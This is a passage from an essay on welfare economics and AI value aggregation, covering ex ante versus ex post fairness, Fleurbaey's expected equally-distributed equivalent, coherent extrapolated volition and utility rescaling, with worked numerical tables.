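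This reply makes the planner consistent, but it requires a way of choosing the relevant time. Ann and Bob may have had equal chances, before birth, of inheriting healthy kidneys. If those chances count, the planner can give Ann the kidney outright and say that Bob has already had his chance. If they don't count, she needs a reason to consider only the chances Ann and Bob have once they are at the hospital.

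Fleurbaey raises a problem he considers more serious. Suppose a change in the climate will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse, with equal probability. Each region would have a utility of 5 without the change. With it, one will have 9 and the other 1. Each region's expected utility is still 5, so W remains 12.5 and the planner judges the change harmless. But once she knows which region has gained, she will score the situation at 10.9, whichever region it is. If the region that gains got 9.2 instead, each region's expected utility would be 5.1 and the planner would even welcome the change, though she is certain to regret it once she knows the outcome.

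Fleurbaey imagines an omniscient being who shares the planner's values and already knows which region will gain. The being would give the same advice whichever region gained, so the planner doesn't need to ask for it.

Someone can value the coin toss without accepting this judgement about the climate. One patient goes without the kidney whatever the hospital does, so the toss makes chances fairer without making the result more unequal. The change in climate creates an inequality that was avoidable. A person could want fair chances where inequality is unavoidable and still object to gambles that create it, but then she needs a rule based on results as well as expectations.

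### When attitudes to risk support the lottery

Bradley and Stefánsson ask which attitudes to risk and inequality would make the coin toss better. They drop state dominance, keep ex ante Pareto, and let both the people and the planner depart from expected utility.

If everyone has the same attitude to risk, ex ante Pareto implies that the toss is as good as giving everyone the certainty equivalent of their gamble. Giving the whole prize to one person is as good as giving everyone the equally-distributed equivalent of that outcome. The planner therefore prefers the toss exactly when the certainty equivalent is larger than the equally-distributed equivalent. The table applies this to a prize of $100, where "square root" means that the person or planner uses the curve √x.

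| People's attitude to risk | Planner's attitude to inequality in money | The toss is as good as | Giving it all to one person is as good as | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | $50 each | $50 each | Neither |
| Neutral | Square root | $50 each | $25 each | The toss |
| Square root | Neutral | $25 each | $50 each | Giving it to one person |
| Square root | Square root | $25 each | $25 each | Neither |

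The last row describes Mennen's machine when it serves risk-averse people. The two amounts match, so the coin has no value. A planner would prefer the coin only if it were more averse to inequality than people are to risk. Participants in the study by Cooper and colleagues were more averse to inequality in life satisfaction than to risk in it.

If people differ in how cautious they are about risk, the toss is better when the equally-distributed equivalent is below the most cautious person's certainty equivalent, and worse when it is above the least cautious person's. Between these limits, whether the toss is better depends on how the planner combines their interests.

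Rank-dependent theories like Buchak's make the coin toss harder to justify. If r(p) = p² for both patients, half a chance of a kidney worth 10 is worth only 2.5 to each. The toss then provides a total of 5, compared with 10 if Ann gets the kidney. A planner who subtracts k times the gap would prefer the toss only if k were above 0.5. At 0.5, which matches Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², she would be indifferent. Buchak's planner is indifferent whenever she doesn't know people's attitudes to risk, because she then uses the same cautious function for their risks and for the distribution. If she does know their attitudes, Buchak wants her to defer to them, and Bradley and Stefánsson see no reason why her aversion to inequality should always exceed the caution of the most cautious person. She also can't apply the theory directly to gambles for the whole society, because it would then imply state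 dominance.

Some rank-dependent theories instead describe people who overrate small chances and underrate larger ones. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and people treat a one-in-three chance as 0.36 and a one-in-two chance as 0.45. A planner who adds up the value of the patients' chances would hold a lottery among three patients, because it would be worth 10.8 in total, compared with 10 for choosing one patient directly. But she would give up some benefit to avoid a lottery between two, which would be worth only 9.

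Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory in which a chance is itself a good and, like money, usually adds less value the more of it a person already has. If half a chance of the kidney is worth 6 units to each patient, the coin toss provides 12 units, split equally, while giving Ann the kidney provides 10, all of them hers. Any planner who doesn't favor inequality will therefore toss the coin, and this doesn't require a particular balance between her own attitude and the patients'.

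In Daniel Ellsberg's experiment, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People who can win $100 by naming the color of a ball drawn from the urn usually bet on red rather than black. The chance of red is one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. If extra chance is worth less the more of it you already have, the unknown chance is worth less than the known one, just as a gamble on money is worth less than its average to someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, considers this idea strongly supported because it explains both Ellsberg's bets and the appeal of fair lotteries.

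The evidence is indirect, since both patients know that the coin is fair. The theory also requires a 50% chance of the kidney to be worth more than half as much as the kidney itself, but Buchak's cautious patients value it at less than half. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a chance can be good for someone who doesn't want it, and that egalitarians can want to equalize chances even if each equal increase in a person's chance is worth the same. A machine that follows people's preferences, as Mennen's does, can't use the first answer.

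People may also differ in how much they value chances, so a biased lottery could do the most good. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that a utilitarian planner might sometimes give bolder people better odds. But the planner will rarely know enough to do this, and the practice would encourage people to become less cautious.

### Pie, paperclips and staples

A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* raised Diamond's objection using the example of six people who want one indivisible slice of pie. Rolling a die seems fair, but each of the six possible results is as unfair as the others. As with the kidney, a machine that maximizes expected utility can't rank the roll above all six results. If one person likes pie slightly more, so that the slice gives five people a utility of 10 and the sixth 10.6, rolling has an expected utility of 10.1 and the machine gives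 the slice to the sixth person instead. The commenter thought that most ways of combining preferences would violate Mennen's first axiom, and did not find this "inherently horrible".

Wei Dai offered a case with more at stake. One agent gets a utility of 1 if at least 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 90 per cent becomes staples. Each gets 0 otherwise. Without the machine they would fight, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning. Suppose we require the machine to leave neither agent worse off in expected utility than the fight would. It can't always make paperclips, because the second agent's expected utility would drop from 0.3 to 0, and it can't always make staples for the same reason. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them would give each agent an expected utility of 0.5.

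On a graph of the two agents' expected utilities, the lotteries between paperclips and staples form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A machine that maximizes a weighted sum of these utilities chooses one end of the line if the weights differ and is indifferent between all points on it if they are equal. It could flip a coin to break the tie, but its utility function would not favor the middle of the line.

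One critic objected that agents who want massively destructive conflict, or who can't compromise, have no right to such a guarantee. The critic added that real people would be more flexible after reflection. Wei Dai answered that the builders may not get to choose whom to protect, because anyone able to stop the project would have a reason to study its design and to stop it if they learned they would lose.

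The remedy proposed in the thread, which one commenter credited to Yudkowsky, was to choose the machine's utility function by tossing a coin. The builders make a paperclip maximizer if the coin lands heads and a staple maximizer if it lands tails. Each agent has an expected utility of 0.5 before the toss, and either machine fully satisfies the axioms. The method also avoids the demand for another toss, because a paperclip maximizer, once built, would not choose one.

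Wei Dai thought this might be "too much of a hack". The agents would have to choose the lottery themselves, and the machine would only carry out its result. He argued that if people's joint preferences require a coin toss to choose between machines, those preferences don't fit expected utility, and neither machine embodies them. His critic asked what "joint preferences" meant and whether anyone had defined them. Epstein and Segal's formula is one possible definition, since it ranks the coin toss above both machines.

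A single lottery at the start also turns a long series of choices into one prize. Suppose the six people will share 600 slices of pie over the years, and each slice is worth as much to a person as the one before. They could roll a die once to decide whose utility function the machine will maximize, or build a machine that rolls for every slice. Each person's expected share is 100 slices under either plan. But with a single roll, one person gets all 600 slices and the others get nothing. A planner who looks only at people's expected utilities when the machine is built has no reason to prefer rolling for every slice.

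## Inequality in outcomes and the limits of unanimity

Suppose the single roll for all the pie came with six extra slices. Each of the six people could then expect 101 slices instead of 100, so all of them would prefer the single roll in advance, although five are certain to end up with nothing. Under ex ante Pareto, the planner must prefer it too. Mennen thought it ridiculous for a group not to prefer what all its members prefer, and his warning against an equality term depends on that premise.

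In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against the premise. They consider choices between a somewhat higher expected value for everyone and a substantially better result for whoever ends up worst off. Their first example is a decision about mammograms that faced the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force in 2009.

### Deciding as if the result were known

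In the two-person example, both people prefer a coin flip for 10 to a sure 4. They agree only because neither knows who will lose. If Ann knew she would lose, she would want the 4, and so would Bob in her place. The planner knows that one of them will lose and that this person, if fully informed, would object to the coin flip. If she is impartial, she can take that objection into account without knowing whose it is.

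Fleurbaey adds that economists normally give informed preferences precedence over preferences based on ignorance. A planner who chooses the coin toss because both people want it respects only their ignorant preferences. Both people may know that the coin is fair, but they still don't know how it will land.

An earlier draft, *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006), makes the point with a selection device that has the winner's name written on it. Whether the planner read "Ann" or "Bob", she would face an outcome in which one person has 10 and the other has nothing, and she would think the two outcomes equally good. So she should judge the device the same way when she can't read the name. A coin is much the same, because the throw determines how it will land. Until it lands, the eventual loser has false hopes and the eventual winner has needless fears.

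The argument works only when the planner knows what the final distribution will look like. If the coin flip gives either both people 10 or both nothing, she can't tell whether they would want the gamble if they knew the result, and their expected utilities are the best guide she has.

Full information alone doesn't favor the sure 4 either, because an informed winner would want the coin as firmly as an informed loser would reject it. Fleurbaey sides with the loser because he gives priority to the informed preferences of the worse-off person. A planner who adds utilities can accept everything he writes about information and still choose the coin, since the winner gains 6 and the loser gives up only 4. Fleurbaey's argument therefore weakens Mennen's objection to an equality term but doesn't give a reason to include one.

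### Does agreeing to a gamble settle the matter?

A defender of ex ante Pareto could say that if the coin is truly random, there is no fact about who will lose, so the two people aren't ignorant of anything. Fleurbaey grants that someone who believes in such randomness would not call their situation ignorance. But he thinks most practical risks come from not knowing the relevant facts, and the planner can be certain that one of the two will lose even if the device is random.

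It is more troubling that the two people know as much as the planner does. Both know that one of them will lose, and they still want the coin. In the law review article *Inequality and Uncertainty*, Adler and Sanchirico (2006) answer that the disagreement arises because each person considers only their own well-being, while the planner also cares about how well-being is distributed. This is convincing if people's utilities cover only their own shares. But their utilities can also include a dislike of inequality, as in the earlier example where that dislike reduced the coin's value to 2.5 for each person. If people still want a gamble after taking the inequality into account, the planner can't say they overlooked it.

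Others defend ex ante Pareto by appealing to responsibility. The economists Peter Hammond and Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested that people have a right to take risks and should live with the consequences. Fleurbaey replies that when we judge how well off people are, we usually leave out whatever we hold them responsible for. If a shopper is responsible for what he buys, for example, we look at his budget rather than his purchases. People can choose which gambles to accept but not how lucky they are, so responsibility would be a reason to ignore their expected utilities and look at their luck, which is the opposite of what ex ante Pareto recommends.

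That is a reply to someone who thinks the result of an accepted gamble is fair, but not to someone who thinks the two people have the right to decide. Adler and Sanchirico set that right aside because they assume welfarism, the view that only people's well-being matters. On that view, autonomy counts only if it makes people better off. A planner who isn't a welfarist still has a reason to let the two people flip the coin.

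In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani argues that the principle isn't completely defined, because whether it applies can depend on how we refer to people. If we call the two people "Ann" and "Bob", the coin gives each an expected utility of 5. If we call them "the winner" and "the loser", it gives the winner 10 for certain and the loser nothing. Mahtani prefers a "supervaluationist" reading, on which a policy is better for everyone in advance only if it is better however we refer to them. The coin fails this test, so a planner who chooses the sure 4 doesn't violate the principle. A coin that gives both people 10 or both nothing passes, because each person's expected utility is then 5 whichever way we refer to them.

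Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, still give some weight to expectations. They hold that, in choices that affect who will exist, we should distribute a combination of people's final well-being and the well-being they could expect if they existed. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, also look for a way to include fair chances in a judgement that starts from final results.

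### Scoring outcomes before averaging

Adler and Sanchirico defend ex post egalitarianism, the concern for equality in the utilities people end up with. The planner scores each possible outcome, taking its inequality into account, and then averages the scores weighted by probability. The earlier planners who subtracted half the gap or added square roots did this whenever they scored each side of the coin separately.

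Such a planner can overrule a preference that everyone holds before the outcome is known, but she never rejects an option that is certain to leave everyone better off. Tossing a coin to decide who gets 10 is not such an option, because whoever loses the toss would have been better off with the sure 4.

Adler and Sanchirico prefer this method to applying the formula to expected utilities, because a planner who does the latter may keep tossing the coin, as in the kidney example. They show that repeated tosses could use up nearly the whole prize. If the prize is 100 units, each new toss uses up 1 unit, and she subtracts half the gap between people's expected utilities from their total, she will keep tossing until only 2 units are left.

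The two methods also give different advice about public policy. Adler and Sanchirico discuss a government that can handle an epidemic either by vaccinating everyone, which places a small burden on each person, or by quarantining the few who fall ill. If everyone is equally exposed and the quarantine has the higher expected value, everyone should prefer it in advance. A planner who scores outcomes first may still choose vaccination, because the quarantine places nearly all the burden on a few people.

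Another example, adapted from Fleurbaey, involves insurance. Suppose half of a population will fall ill and nobody knows who. A person's utility is the square root of their money if they are healthy and half of that if they are ill, and there are 100 units of money per person. Money does less for people when they are ill, so if they can trade between the two situations at fair prices, they will choose 160 units if healthy and 40 if ill. This gives them an expected utility of about 7.9, compared with 7.5 if they have 100 units either way, but those who fall ill have a utility of 3.2 instead of 5. A planner who adds the square roots of utilities would rather give everyone 100 units. For the sake of the people who will fall ill and regret the contract, she would reject it even though everyone wanted to sign it.

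But this planner also overrules people when there is no inequality to prevent. Suppose the coin gives both people 10 or both nothing. Both prefer it to a sure 4 each, and they end up equal either way. She adds square roots, so she scores the coin at about 3.2 and the sure option at 4, and refuses the coin. As with the single patient in the impairment example, her curve makes her more cautious about risk than the people she is choosing for.

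Adler and Sanchirico suggest that a committed prioritarian might accept this result as justified paternalism. They also point out that only some rules produce it. For example, if we subtract half the gap from the total, the shared coin scores 10 and the sure option 8, so the planner lets both people gamble. Fleurbaey considers the disregard for people's preferences extreme and hard to justify, and has looked for all the rules that avoid it.

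### The expected equally-distributed equivalent

Fleurbaey's remedy is to convert each outcome into its equally-distributed equivalent before averaging. If the planner's curve is φ, she applies φ to each person's utility, averages the results, and then undoes the curve:

e = φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + φ(u₂) + … + φ(uₙ))/n]

She does this for every possible outcome and averages the values of e using the outcomes' probabilities. The result is the expected equally-distributed equivalent.

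Suppose φ is the square root. When one person has 10 and the other has nothing, the square roots are 3.16 and 0. Their average is 1.58, whose square is 2.5. The table compares this rule with the sum of square roots.

| | Each person's expected utility | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equally-distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin decides who gets 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Sure 4 for each | 4 | 4 | 4 |
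| Coin gives both 10 or both nothing | 5 | 3.2 | 5 |

The new rule still overrules both people on the first coin toss, but it allows the shared one. When everyone has the same utility, inverting the curve returns that utility, so the planner adds no risk aversion of her own.

Fleurbaey derived the rule from state dominance and two limited versions of the Pareto principle:

- Pareto without risk: if everyone is better off in one certain outcome than in another, the first is better.
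- Pareto for equal risk: suppose two gambles both leave everyone equal whatever happens. If everyone has a higher expected utility under one of them, that one is better.

The proof starts with any outcome, such as 10 for one person and nothing for the other. Pareto without risk, together with the assumption that the planner's ranking has no sudden jumps, implies that exactly one level would be as good as this outcome if everybody had it. State dominance then lets us replace each possible outcome of a gamble with its equivalent level without changing how good the gamble is. Everyone is now equal whatever happens, so Pareto for equal risk applies and we can rank the gambles by people's expected utilities. For example, each side of the first coin is as good as 2.5 for both people, so the coin is as good as a sure 2.5 and worse than a sure 4.

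Fleurbaey derives the averaging from the way people judge their own risks, rather than assuming, as Harsanyi and Mennen did, that the planner maximizes expected utility. His conditions leave the shape of φ open. If φ is a straight line, the equally-distributed equivalent is the average, and the planner ranks options by total utility. The conditions therefore allow an equality term but don't require one.

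If we halve the formula that subtracts half the gap, it also gives an equally-distributed equivalent, because two people with the same utility then score that utility. Fleurbaey shows that rules of this type respect people's expected utilities in more cases: whenever a gamble can't change who is ahead of whom. Suppose Ann has 9 whatever happens, and Bob can choose between a sure 3.5 and a coin flip for 8 or nothing. He prefers the coin flip and will stay behind Ann either way. With square roots, the planner scores the coin flip at 5.4 and the sure option at 5.9, so she stops him. With the halved gap formula, she scores the coin flip at about 5.3 and the sure option at about 4.9, so the planner lets him gamble.

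The remedy also affects how we compare dangers. In each of three hypothetical hazards, two people each have a 50% chance of dying. Surviving has a utility of 10 and dying a utility of 0, so each person's prospects are the same in all three.

| Hazard | Expected equally-distributed equivalent with square roots |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of the two dies | 2.5 |
| Each person's risk is independent | 3.75 |
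| Both die or neither does | 5 |

Fleurbaey finds it intuitive that a hazard certain to kill somebody is the worst. Many people would object to the rest of the ranking, because they especially want to avoid a disaster that kills everyone. He thinks they are worried about the effect on later generations, whom the planner should already have included in the population. If she has counted everybody affected, the third hazard offers the best chance that no one dies.

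### Robinson, Friday and the dead

A drawback of the remedy is that a judgement about one person's gamble can depend on people the gamble doesn't affect. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, illustrate this with Robinson Crusoe, who wants to climb a tree while Friday is on the other side of the island. In our numerical version, Robinson has a utility of 5 if he stays on the ground. If he climbs, he is equally likely to get 10 or 2, so his expected utility is 6. The planner uses the halved gap formula.

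| Friday's utility | Score if Robinson stays | Score if Robinson climbs | Planner prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | Climbing |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | Staying |
| 12 | 6.75 | 7.5 | Climbing |

Robinson's climb doesn't affect Friday, but the planner needs to know how well off Friday is to judge the climb. If Friday has 5, Robinson ends up ahead of him if the climb goes well and behind him if it goes badly. The gain then goes to the better-off person, and the loss falls on the worse-off one.

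In real life, the only people who face no risk are the dead. A planner who includes them in her evaluation may have to find out how well past generations lived before she can approve a risk that only living people will bear. If she leaves them out, her evaluation depends on when she makes it, since people she counts today will later be dead. Fleurbaey calls this a deep failure of rationality, although he expects it to cause few inconsistencies in practice.

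He also offers a partial defense of counting the dead. Under the halved gap formula, later generations may take any risk that is sure to leave them better off than their ancestors. The dead make a difference only if bad luck could leave later generations worse off than their ancestors, a prospect many people already find alarming. He compares this to sustainability. The comparison makes the result easier to accept for whole generations, but it doesn't help explain to Robinson why Friday's situation should keep him on the ground.

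Another of Fleurbaey's results makes the problem worse for anyone who wants an equality term. Suppose the planner must let a group take a risk if everyone in the group shares it equally, all of them want it, and nobody else is affected or bears any risk. Together with state dominance, this requirement implies that she must rank options by a weighted sum of expected utilities. An example with a fair coin shows why, with Ann's utility listed first in each pair.

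| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay safe | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Ann gambles alone | 10.1, 5 | 0.1, 5 |
| Both gamble together | 7.4, 7.4 | 2.4, 2.4 |

If Ann gambles alone, her expected utility is 5.1 and Bob isn't affected, so this is better than staying safe. If they gamble together, each has an expected utility of only 4.9, so this is worse than staying safe, and therefore worse than Ann gambling alone. But a planner who uses square roots prefers the joint gamble's result whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by state dominance she must rank the joint gamble at least as high as Ann's, which contradicts the first ranking. With smaller margins, the same conflict arises for a planner with any aversion to inequality.

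The full-information argument doesn't help her here. When Ann gambles alone, nobody is certain to lose, so the planner can't claim to know that an informed person would object. A defender of Mennen could therefore give up ex ante Pareto, keep this narrower principle and still reach his conclusion. Fleurbaey regards the result as a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general. His best reply is that the planner knows a win would go to the better-off of the two and a loss to the worse-off, which Ann may be ignoring. But that is a reason to stop Ann only if we already think Bob's position should matter to her choice.

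Fleurbaey and Zuber looked for rules that avoid at least part of the problem. They required that the planner's judgement not depend on how well off unaffected people are, provided those people bear no risk. Given Fleurbaey's other conditions and equal treatment of everyone, the only rules left are average utility and rules that multiply people's utilities, as the geometric mean does. For Robinson and Friday, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their utilities. Friday's utility contributes the same factor to the scores for staying and climbing, so it can't change which is higher. Without that factor, climbing scores 2.29 and staying 2.24, so the planner lets Robinson climb.

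The number of unaffected people still matters, however. If a third person lives on the island, the geometric mean uses cube roots, and climbing scores 1.707 against 1.710 for staying, so the planner now keeps Robinson on the ground. Fleurbaey and Zuber find that if we also rule out any influence from the number of unaffected people, the planner can respect people's wishes about equal risks only in groups of one particular size. She could respect Robinson's wish to take a risk alone, for instance, but not everyone's wish to take one together.

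The geometric mean also requires every utility to be positive, and because the zero of a vNM scale is arbitrary, someone has to choose it. If utilities can take any positive value, no other rule that meets the conditions is more averse to inequality than the geometric mean. A planner who wants more aversion has to fit everyone's utilities into a narrow range.

### When cautious people look worse off

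Any equality term needs a way to tell who is worse off. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, argue that we can't always tell in a way that is both rational and respectful of people's preferences, even if we set aside how to add up different people's interests. They state three principles for comparing how well off people are:

- If one person's result is at least as good as another's in every possible state of the world, the first person's situation is at least as good.
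- A person's situation is better exactly when her own expected utility is higher.
- When there is no risk, attitudes to risk don't matter. If two people want the same things and have the same sure income, they are equally well off.

No ranking satisfies all three principles, although the third looks harmless and economists often rely on something like it when they compare people's situations without asking how they feel about gambling. Suppose a gamble pays $10,000 or $40,000 with equal chances. A cautious person whose utility is the square root of income finds it as good as a sure $22,500. A risk-neutral person prefers the gamble, because it pays $25,000 on average.

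By the third principle, the two people would be equally well off with $10,000 each, and also with $40,000 each. The gamble therefore gives them equally good results in every state, so by the first principle it leaves them equally well off. They would also be equally well off with $22,500 each. Since the cautious person is as well off with the gamble as with $22,500, the risk-neutral person must be too. But he prefers the gamble to $22,500, which contradicts the second principle.

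We could give up the first principle and compare people by their certainty equivalents. Suppose the risk-neutral person instead faces a gamble paying $9,000 or $37,000. His certainty equivalent is $23,000 and the cautious person's is $22,500, so he counts as better off even though he is sure to receive less. Fleurbaey and Zuber imagine a government that teaches future people to be less cautious and charges them for the lessons. The program could raise their certainty equivalents while leaving every one of them with less money whatever happened. The government would know in advance that it would later want to cancel the program, so Fleurbaey and Zuber consider giving up the first principle the least attractive option.

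They think it would be reasonable to give up either of the other two principles. The planner could judge everyone's risks with one standard utility function, chosen for reasons that society accepts. She would then sometimes overrule a cautious person about a gamble that affects nobody else. Or she could let attitudes to risk count even when nothing is uncertain, and treat caution as a burden. A cautious person would then count as worse off than a bold one with the same sure income, so a planner with an equality term would have a reason to give the cautious person more.

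The puzzle also affects the expected equally-distributed equivalent. Fleurbaey and Zuber earlier combined that rule with comparisons that ignore attitudes to risk, for a fixed population with fixed preferences. They now show that the combination fails if the same rule must work when people's attitudes to risk may change, even if the rule respects unanimous preferences only about equal risks. They came to the problem through sustainability, where a planner must judge what to leave to future generations without knowing what they will want.

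## Where equality can enter an AI's objective

Mennen took people's preferences as fixed, but coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal named in his title, replaces people's present preferences with those they would have under better conditions. A designer who follows it has to decide which version of each person's preferences to use before deciding how to combine them across people.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

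*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces its concept of *volition* with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, mistakenly believing that the diamond is there rather than in box B. His decision is to take A, but his volition is to take B, because he would choose B if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful machine should do for humanity what a helpful friend would do for Fred. It would work out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together.

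Yudkowsky proposed a machine that would act where people's extrapolated wishes *cohere*, rather than one that adds up their utilities. Coherence depends on how many people agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their wishes are. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity into one particular future. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down.

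Suppose a change would give 60 people 1 unit of utility each and take 1 unit from each of 40 others. A machine that adds utilities makes the change, because the total rises by 20. Yudkowsky's machine might not, because it waits for broad agreement. A machine that waits for agreement doesn't rank every pair of options, so it violates Harsanyi's premise that the planner's ranking is complete. Mennen's sum is one way to make Yudkowsky's idea exact, but it adds up utilities instead of requiring broad agreement.

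Yudkowsky also lets people choose which of their own desires count. Harsanyi and Dworkin would have left out everyone's preferences about what others get, whereas Yudkowsky's machine would count a desire of Fred's only if Fred wants it included in his volition. If Fred is ashamed of his envy but stands by his sense of fairness, only the sense of fairness would count.

Once an AI has a vNM utility function for each person, concern for equality can enter its objective in five places: the weights and scaling, people's own utilities, a score for each outcome, a score for expected utilities, and a constraint or procedure. The table gives examples, assuming people follow expected utility theory and agree about probabilities.

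| Where equality enters | Example | Does the machine follow expected utility? | Does it respect ex ante Pareto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and scaling | Bob's utility counts double because he is ill | Yes | Yes |
| People's own utilities | Ann and Bob both dislike the gap between them | Yes | Yes |
| A score for each outcome | Subtract half the gap, then average over outcomes | Yes | No |
| A score for expected utilities | Multiply Ann's expected utility by Bob's | No | Yes |
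| Constraint: minimum expectation | Each person must expect at least 3 | No | Yes |
| Constraint: minimum result | Each person must end up with at least 3 | No | No |
| Procedure: lottery | Toss a coin to choose whose utility function the machine maximizes | Only after the toss | Only if no compromise is better for both |

### Choosing weights and scales

A designer can give the badly off more weight without giving up any of Harsanyi's premises, as long as each person's weight is the same in every choice. A comment under *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives an example in which the weights vary. Alice gets 10 units of utility from a cure for prostate cancer and 15 from a cure for breast cancer, while Bob gets 100 and 150. To be fair, the designer doubles Alice's weight on breast cancer and Bob's on prostate cancer, since those are the diseases most likely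 to affect them. The prostate cancer cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cancer cure 30 + 150 = 180, so the AI chooses the prostate cancer cure even though both people prefer the breast cancer cure.

Rescaling a person's utilities has the same effect as changing their weight, so a designer who puts everyone on a common scale is already deciding how much each person will get.

The most familiar method gives everyone 0 for their worst possible outcome and 1 for their best. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that Kenneth Arrow credited this idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951, apparently from conversation. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares this method with several others. The article is mostly about how to weigh moral theories when we don't know which is right, but it treats the problem of weighing people as formally the same. It judges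 each method by a principle of "equal say" and tentatively favors giving everyone's utilities the same variance. To do this, we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how far those utilities typically lie from their average.

In a small example, ten possible outcomes count equally. Ann's utility is 10 for five of them and 0 for the other five. Bob's is 10 for one outcome, 0 for another and 5 for the remaining eight. Their utilities already have the same range, but Ann's standard deviation is 5 and Bob's is about 2.24. The machine must choose between X, which gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and Y, which gives Ann 0 and Bob 5.

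| Scaling | X: Ann, Bob | Total for X | Y: Ann, Bob | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same range | 10, 0 | 10 | 0, 5 | 5 |
| Same variance | 2, 0 | 2 | 0, 2.24 | 2.24 |

The machine chooses Ann's preferred option if it scales both people's utilities to the same range, and Bob's if it scales them to the same variance. Neither person's preferences change, and the machine adds the utilities with equal weights in both cases.

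Ann does well under range scaling because she sees everything as either very good or very bad. The article illustrates this with Sophie, who has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer is at her door, and lying would save her family. Range scaling makes one lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so Sophie must tell the truth. A person with an absolute view would gain the same advantage over people with more graded views.

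Sen mentioned another scale, on which each person's worst outcome gets 0 and all their utilities add up to 1. Suppose one person has nine equally good outcomes and one disaster, while another has nine equally poor outcomes and one windfall. On Sen's scale, avoiding the disaster is worth 1/9 and getting the windfall is worth 1. Scales that give everyone the same range or the same variance value the two changes equally, which seems fairer, since one pattern is the other turned upside down.

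We also need to decide which outcomes to include when rescaling utilities. If the machine rescales everyone's utilities separately for each choice between two options, everybody has the same gap between them, so adding utilities amounts to a majority vote. If three people rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the machine's preferences form a cycle. The machine can avoid this by using one scale for all the choices it might ever face, but then it needs a probability for each of those choices. The article accepts this requirement because its aim is a correct standard, not a practical procedure.

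### Utility monsters after rescaling

Mennen's answer to the utility monster was to multiply its utilities by a small number. Suppose the monster gets 1,000√x from x units of goods and Ann gets √x. A machine that maximizes the sum of these utilities gives the monster all but about 0.0001 of 100 units. Mennen's answer works in this case because giving both people's utilities the same range or variance makes their curves coincide, as 2√x and √x did earlier, so each person gets 50 units.

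But we may know from evidence other than choices between gambles that the monster really gains more than Ann. The monster may be a person in agony who needs the goods as medicine, while Ann would use them for comfort. In that case, a designer who rescales both people's utilities to the same range ignores a real difference in need.

A small multiplier also fixes a single rate at which the machine trades other people's utility for the monster's, whatever the amounts, as one reply in the thread noted. If the rate is low enough to stop the monster from taking everything, the machine discounts the monster's escape from starvation as heavily as its thousandth luxury. An equality term can give the monster priority while it is badly off and less priority once it is well off.

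Rescaling creates new utility monsters. Suppose somebody cares about only one outcome in a hundred and is indifferent among the rest. When everyone's utilities have equal variance, the gap between that outcome and the others is about 10 for him, while the gap between good and bad outcomes is 2 for someone like Ann. He can therefore outweigh five Anns on the one matter he cares about. We might accept this because he has no influence over anything else, but his opponents on that matter could hardly see it as equality.

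People also have a reason to misreport their utilities. If Bob knows that the machine will choose between X and Y, he can claim that his eight middling outcomes are as good as his best. This raises Y's total from 5 to 10 when utilities are scaled to equal range, which ties it with X, and from 2.24 to 3.33 when they are scaled to equal variance. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every scaling method that respects unanimity is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one person a dictator. A machine that reads minds would detect the lie, but a commenter in Mennen's thread imagined people changing their actual preferences beforehand, so that they would become utility monsters only if the machine rewarded it.

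### Leaving equality to the people served

People's own utilities can include a concern for equality. If they do, a designer who adds a penalty for inequality counts that concern twice. Relying on those utilities alone keeps every premise of the theorem, but it can disadvantage the people who care most about others.

An example in the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* has an egoist, whose utility is his own happiness, and an altruist, whose utility is the average of his own happiness and the egoist's. If the machine adds their utilities, the egoist's happiness counts for 1½ and the altruist's for ½. We could give the altruist's utility function more weight, but their happiness counts equally only if the egoist's utility function has a weight of zero. A reply suggested that we might use only the altruist's utility function. The machine would then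 be following only one person's preferences, and the result would be fair to both people only because the altruist values their happiness equally.

Some concerns for fairness don't fit into a vNM utility function. Wei Dai noted that, as an altruist, he might not want his actions to make anyone worse off in expectation. In his example, where one agent wants paperclips and the other wants staples, he might therefore prefer a coin toss to either outcome for certain. His own preferences would then violate the vNM independence axiom, even before the AI combined them with anyone else's.

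### One product in two places

The economist John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers should choose the option with the largest product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. A product favors equality, since 5 × 5 is more than 9 × 1. But its effect under uncertainty depends on whether the machine multiplies before or after averaging over possible outcomes. We can show this by adding two options to the two-person example and setting each person's starting utility to 0.

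| | Multiply expected utilities | Multiply utilities in each outcome, then average |
|---|---|---|
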